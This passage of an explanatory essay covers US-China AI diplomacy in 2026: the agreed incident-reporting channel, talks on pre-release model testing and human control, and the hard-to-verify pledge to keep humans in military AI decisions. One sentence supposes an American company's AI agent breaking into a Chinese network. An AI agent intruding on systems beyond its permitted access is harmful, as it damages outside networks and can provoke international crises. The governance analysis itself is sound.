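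After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

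An incident channel suits this trade-off well because each side decides what to send and neither has to let in inspectors. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, an alert could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

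The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, American officials could not have warned China during the 29 days that OpenAI kept quiet unless the company had told them.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). General testing methods are fairly safe to share, and they could help the two governments agree on what counts as dangerous. Detailed tests are riskier to share, for the same reasons that the NSA keeps its hacking tests secret.

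Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disputes over chips and export controls remain.

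Bessent emphasised afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. AsiaOne's report quotes both versions, but the first covers any military decision, while the second covers only large operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

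The promise would be very hard to verify. A foreign observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer considered the decision or merely approved what a computer recommended. To find out, an inspector would have to see how the other side commands its forces, which is close to the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The promise may still be useful, because both countries have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war.

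The Cairo Review predicted much of this before the September summit. It expected the dialogue to help manage crises rather than control arms, because Washington would insist that safety talks not transfer technology, and Beijing would insist that they not become a means of containment. It suggested a narrow agenda, including incident reports, the security of model weights, and notice before the release of models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. So far the two governments have publicly agreed only on the incident channel.

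Chatham House thinks a durable system of international rules may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than cooperating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.
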